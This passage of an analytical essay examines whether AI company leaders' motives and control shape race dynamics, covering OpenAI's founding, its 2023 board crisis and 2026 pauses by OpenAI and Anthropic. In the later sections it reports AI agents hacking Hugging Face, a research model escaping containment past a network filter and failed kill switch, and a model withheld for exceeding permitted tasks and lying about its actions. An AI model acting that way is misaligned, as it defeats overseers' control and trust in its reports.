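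In the same email they asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they hadn't objected to Musk's terms sooner because the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had influenced their own decisions. People rarely describe their own self-serving reasoning so clearly while it is happening. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had "had enough".

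OpenAI says the talks ended because it refused to give Musk full control. Musk says Altman and Brockman stole a charity to enrich themselves. In May 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI in less than two hours, after its lawyers argued that Musk had supported a profit-making arm and sued too late (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). The verdict therefore doesn't establish whose motives were better.

The saviour premium gives even a sincere founder a reason to want control, so wanting it isn't proof of bad faith. Concern for safety is easier to tell apart from self-interest when the two conflict. Sutskever and Brockman sent their email knowing that it might cost them Musk's money. Early employees also gave up pay. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year, while OpenAI's founding team received $275,000 and some Y Combinator stock. Giving up that much pay makes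 greed a poor explanation for joining, but they could still have wanted to make history.

Brockman's record can support either side. According to *The New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, Amodei hired a policy adviser at OpenAI in 2017 who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. The adviser recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. In January 2018, however, Brockman wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same passage, he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", so he could have been sincere and also have seen that the position was useful.

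The same email shows how optimism could make ambition feel responsible. Brockman believed that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. Six months earlier, Sutskever had promised that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool an AI, by the end of August, but it didn't. People who expect to solve safety that quickly have little reason to fear that a race would leave too little time.

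### Did they make the race faster?

In 2011 Legg warned that an arms race could follow if large companies or governments secretly began to panic about AI. Four years later, fear of DeepMind, the company he had co-founded, helped persuade Altman and Musk to start a competitor. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired, and he asked Musk whether he could raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

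OpenAI's founders also planned to compete on computing power. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to increase the number of specialised chips for training AI from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to spend exponentially more on hardware each year. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned in 2018 that OpenAI might be making things worse, because if it couldn't keep up with Google but kept publishing its research, it would be helping Google for free. OpenAI did keep up, and ChatGPT's success led Google to accept more risk.

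Anthropic's founders helped speed up AI development before they started the company. *Core views on AI safety* says that members of the founding team worked out how predictably AI improves with size and then led the effort to train GPT-3, "arguably the first modern 'large' language model". Anthropic later showed restraint by using the first version of Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public only when the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

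Critics say Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would never push the frontier forward, and that it has since done so repeatedly. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak objects that Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* leaves out the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, all of whom stand to gain by going faster. He also asks why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. Anthropic does admit in the document that working on AI may have biased its view of how fast the field will advance, and that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous systems.

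Defenders can reply that the delay from staying out would have been short, because cheaper computers and Google's money were driving progress anyway. A warning from inside a leading company also attracts more attention than one from outside, as the response to Evan Hubinger's replies to Coxon showed. *Core views on AI safety* says that if safe AI proved close to impossible, Anthropic's role would be to sound the alarm and perhaps to help halt progress. Someone without a frontier model would find it harder to produce evidence for such a warning.

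A safety-minded company can make dangerous AI arrive sooner and still reduce the risk of catastrophe, provided it speeds up safety research even more. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in six years without the company and in four years with it. If the company doubles the pace of safety research, the world gets the equivalent of eight years of work at the original pace instead of six. But if dangerous AI arrives in two and a half years rather than four, the world gets only five. There is fairly good evidence that these companies sped up the race, because we can see the models they built and how their rivals responded. The benefit is harder to judge because it depends on how much their safety research would help with systems that don't exist yet.

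## Would a more cautious leader make a company act differently?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI believing they could build AI more responsibly than OpenAI would. That belief makes sense only if a company's behaviour depends on who runs it, but a race can push cautious and bold leaders to the same decision. In the version of Tan's model where it is uncertain whether the rival will deploy, cautious and bold leaders chose differently only when the chance of the rival deploying was between 20% and 60%. Both waited when the chance was lower and raced when it was higher. In the online race for two pounds, players' risk tolerance didn't predict their choices.

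### Do companies take after their chief executives?

In 2003 Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tested whether managers carry a style from one company to the next. They followed just over 500 top executives who had each worked for at least two large American companies between 1969 and 1999. For example, if an executive's first company borrowed more than its history and the state of the economy would suggest, they checked whether the second company did the same after that executive arrived. Knowing who was in charge helped predict how much companies invested, borrowed and spent on acquisitions. Executives with MBAs tended to be more aggressive, and those from older generations more conservative.

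Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied chief executives' beliefs. An executive's job and savings already depend on the company, so financial advisers would usually recommend cashing in a share option once it pays well. Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives who kept such options until the last year before they expired as overconfident. In their 2008 study of large American companies, these chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. Investors also liked their deals less. Share prices fell by an average of 0.9% when the deals were announced, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives' deals.

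A taste for risk could also lead a chief executive to keep an option. But the overconfident chief executives made most of their extra acquisitions when they could pay without raising outside money. That makes sense if they thought investors undervalued their shares. Someone who just liked risk would be happy to take it with new shareholders' money.

The main objection to both studies, which also applies to the one about pilots, is that a board may choose a leader to fit a strategy it already has. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in 2013 by looking at companies whose chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired on schedule, so the board hadn't forced the change. Their policies changed no more than usual under the new leader. Unusually large changes followed only the other departures, when the board was more likely to want a new direction.

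Still, leaders do seem to matter in some companies. In 2020 Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon reported that Danish companies earned and invested less when their chief executive was in hospital. The effect was larger in growing companies and in industries that rely on skilled people, and AI companies fit both descriptions. The hospital stays of other senior managers had no similar effect. This shows that companies do worse when their chief executive is absent, but it doesn't show that a leader's attitude to risk shapes their decisions.

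The objection about boards is also weaker for founders. No board hired Mark Zuckerberg or Dario Amodei to carry out a strategy it had already chosen. A leader's character should matter more when nobody can overrule them. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found in 2005 that large American companies had more variable share returns when power was concentrated in the chief executive, for example because he was also a founder or the only manager on the board.

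### Who can overrule the head of an AI company?

By this standard, the five main companies differ a great deal.

| Company | Leader | Who could overrule him |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board, which a non-profit foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board, most of which an independent trust elects |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Google's chief executive and its parent company's board |
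| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody in the company, since he has about 61% of the votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Nobody in the company, since he controls its owner, SpaceX |

OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation then owned about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, but it can replace the company's directors at any time. When the structure took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the people who could overrule that board were mostly its own members. The foundation's safety committee, which Altman doesn't sit on, can stop the release of a model. For everyday decisions, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's leaders can reject these recommendations, and the safety committee oversees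 the leaders' decisions.

Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of shares, only one of which the public could buy. One class is for the trust, which chooses some of the directors, and another is for the co-founders, who have enough votes to choose the rest. A third is for employees, who vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take over only once enough founders have left.

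The trust hasn't always used its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 one of the trust's four seats on the seven-person board was empty. If the remaining directors split three to three, the chief executive had the deciding vote.

Hassabis is the only one of the five with a boss. For years DeepMind tried to negotiate more independence from Google, partly so that no single company would control powerful AI, but in 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks. If Hassabis wanted to slow down and Google didn't, Google would probably win. A more cautious leader would make the most difference at Meta and xAI, where the leader has the most control, but that control also means nobody could appoint one against the present leader's wishes.

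### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board tried to replace the company's leader, Sam Altman, in 2023. The six-person non-profit board controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November, four of its members voted to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the public did.

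That Sunday the board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the livestreaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Two months earlier Shear had written that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to a 1 or a 2. For about three days OpenAI had a leader who openly wanted to slow down. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. By Wednesday Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

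Many employees trusted Altman, but they also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and those shares would have become nearly worthless if OpenAI had collapsed.

In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever testified for Musk's lawsuit that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the request of other directors, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. He also thought the board had rushed the process because its members lacked experience.

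Sutskever testified that during the crisis the board discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. The plan failed after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The merger would have been the best test yet of whether the same company behaves differently under another leader.

The board didn't dismiss Altman for risking humanity's survival. Shear said that no specific disagreement about safety caused the decision, and a law firm that later investigated blamed a breakdown in trust. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that safety was a factor, because Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. A board has to be able to trust what its chief executive tells it to judge how much risk he is taking.

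The episode shows that a board's legal power has little effect if the staff won't follow its decisions. Employees of an AI company can get another job the same week and take what they know with them. They could threaten to leave to restrain a reckless leader, but in 2023 they used that threat to bring back a leader their board distrusted.

### Reading a pause

In 2026 Altman and Amodei both slowed down without anyone replacing them. This seems to fit the survival-stake argument, but a company can also pause because the public is angry, its product is faulty, or it hopes its rivals will do the same. These motives should lead to different behaviour.

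| Motive | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fear of a catastrophe | The company gives up something valuable over a danger that outsiders don't know about |
| Outside pressure | It acts after bad publicity and relaxes when attention moves on |
| Commercial prudence | It withholds models that would upset customers but goes on using them itself |
| Coordination | It announces the delay, lets others check it, and speeds up again if rivals don't follow |

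Even the first pattern wouldn't prove that leaders feared for their own lives, because a leader who cared only about other people would behave the same way.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted some uses of its most capable models in research after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It slowed work on Astra because its own safety rules required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

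OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI began to monitor its models more closely, which takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

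These costs were real, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that the company could have acted sooner. Leaders who feared for their lives should have responded to the warning signs, while those who feared only a scandal had less reason to act before one broke. The delay makes the company's actions in August look more like a response to pressure, though warnings often seem obvious only after an accident. The breach may also have convinced OpenAI's leaders that the danger was real. In that case, their wish to survive did make them careful, but only after they came to see the risk as higher.

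The September pause is better evidence of fear. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes how a research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filter that controlled its access to internet addresses. OpenAI's kill switch also failed. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models that day and didn't resume until 1 October. No customer had complained, and OpenAI acted too quickly for publicity to have forced it to stop. But Altman had promised nine days earlier that he would stop if he had to, so carrying on would have been very embarrassing if the news had leaked.

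OpenAI kept some changes after the pause. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, its frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If outside pressure were the only motive, we would expect OpenAI to drop these measures once people stopped paying attention. It is too early to tell whether it will.

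### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether it kept to the tasks it had permission to do, and the other whether it reported its actions honestly.

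Commercial prudence would be enough to explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026), but customers don't want an assistant that opens their apps without permission and then lies about it. OpenAI also still had a new flagship to sell, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

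To tell whether it was the whole explanation, we would need to know if OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra for its own research. A company worried only about its customers would have no reason to stop, but a deceptive model can be just as dangerous inside the company that built it. We would also want to know who made the decision. If Altman wanted to launch and his safety staff talked him out of it, OpenAI's procedures deserve the credit rather than his character.

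Altman was also in charge in April 2025, when some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had only days to check its models. His character is unlikely to have changed much since then, so something else must explain most of the company's new caution. His character may still matter, since a more cautious leader might have given the testers more time.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is the hardest to attribute to a scandal. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he wanted time to make the model better aligned and harder to steal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" because American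 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay matters much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so it can presumably make up most of the lost time. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but at two and a half days each, gaining one year would take 146 such delays.

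This estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and postponing them wasn't the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its next model from theft, it could make the world safer even if those capabilities arrive just as soon. But the estimate does weaken the claim that Anthropic made an enormous sacrifice. If the delay barely slows the company down, even a leader with little fear of death could accept it.

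Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. This could matter more, because the wait would apply to every generation. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85, which he judges to be a small change.

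Anthropic has something to lose by waiting. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors in October that it would fall behind its rivals unless AI helped build its next models, and that it wouldn't slow down alone. But a month later it slowed down slightly on its own.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. If shareholders had expected the company to lose its lead because of the delay, the price should have fallen. But Amodei also proposed laws that would slow everyone down, and investors may have liked rules that could protect a company already in front.

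The proposed laws suggest that Amodei was mainly trying to coordinate. He says Anthropic's measures demonstrate its belief in the principles he wants to make compulsory, including a 60-to-90-day waiting period for every frontier company. A small sacrifice can help coordination if it shows rivals and politicians that slowing down is possible. But in the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down only in response to a commitment that is hard to break, and Anthropic can end an experiment whenever it likes.

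Rivals also need to know that the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another argues that this is more than a delay because Anthropic is making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safer. The outside evaluators Anthropic has started to let in could help settle this by checking whether the company had planned to train in November and what it used its chips for instead.

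Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it has to give something up and sometimes doesn't. January will be a more revealing test than the announcement. If Anthropic hasn't met its new standard by then and its rivals are still training, a leader who fears a catastrophe should extend the delay even as Anthropic loses more by waiting. A leader who wanted only to set an example would have less reason to keep waiting if nobody had followed it.
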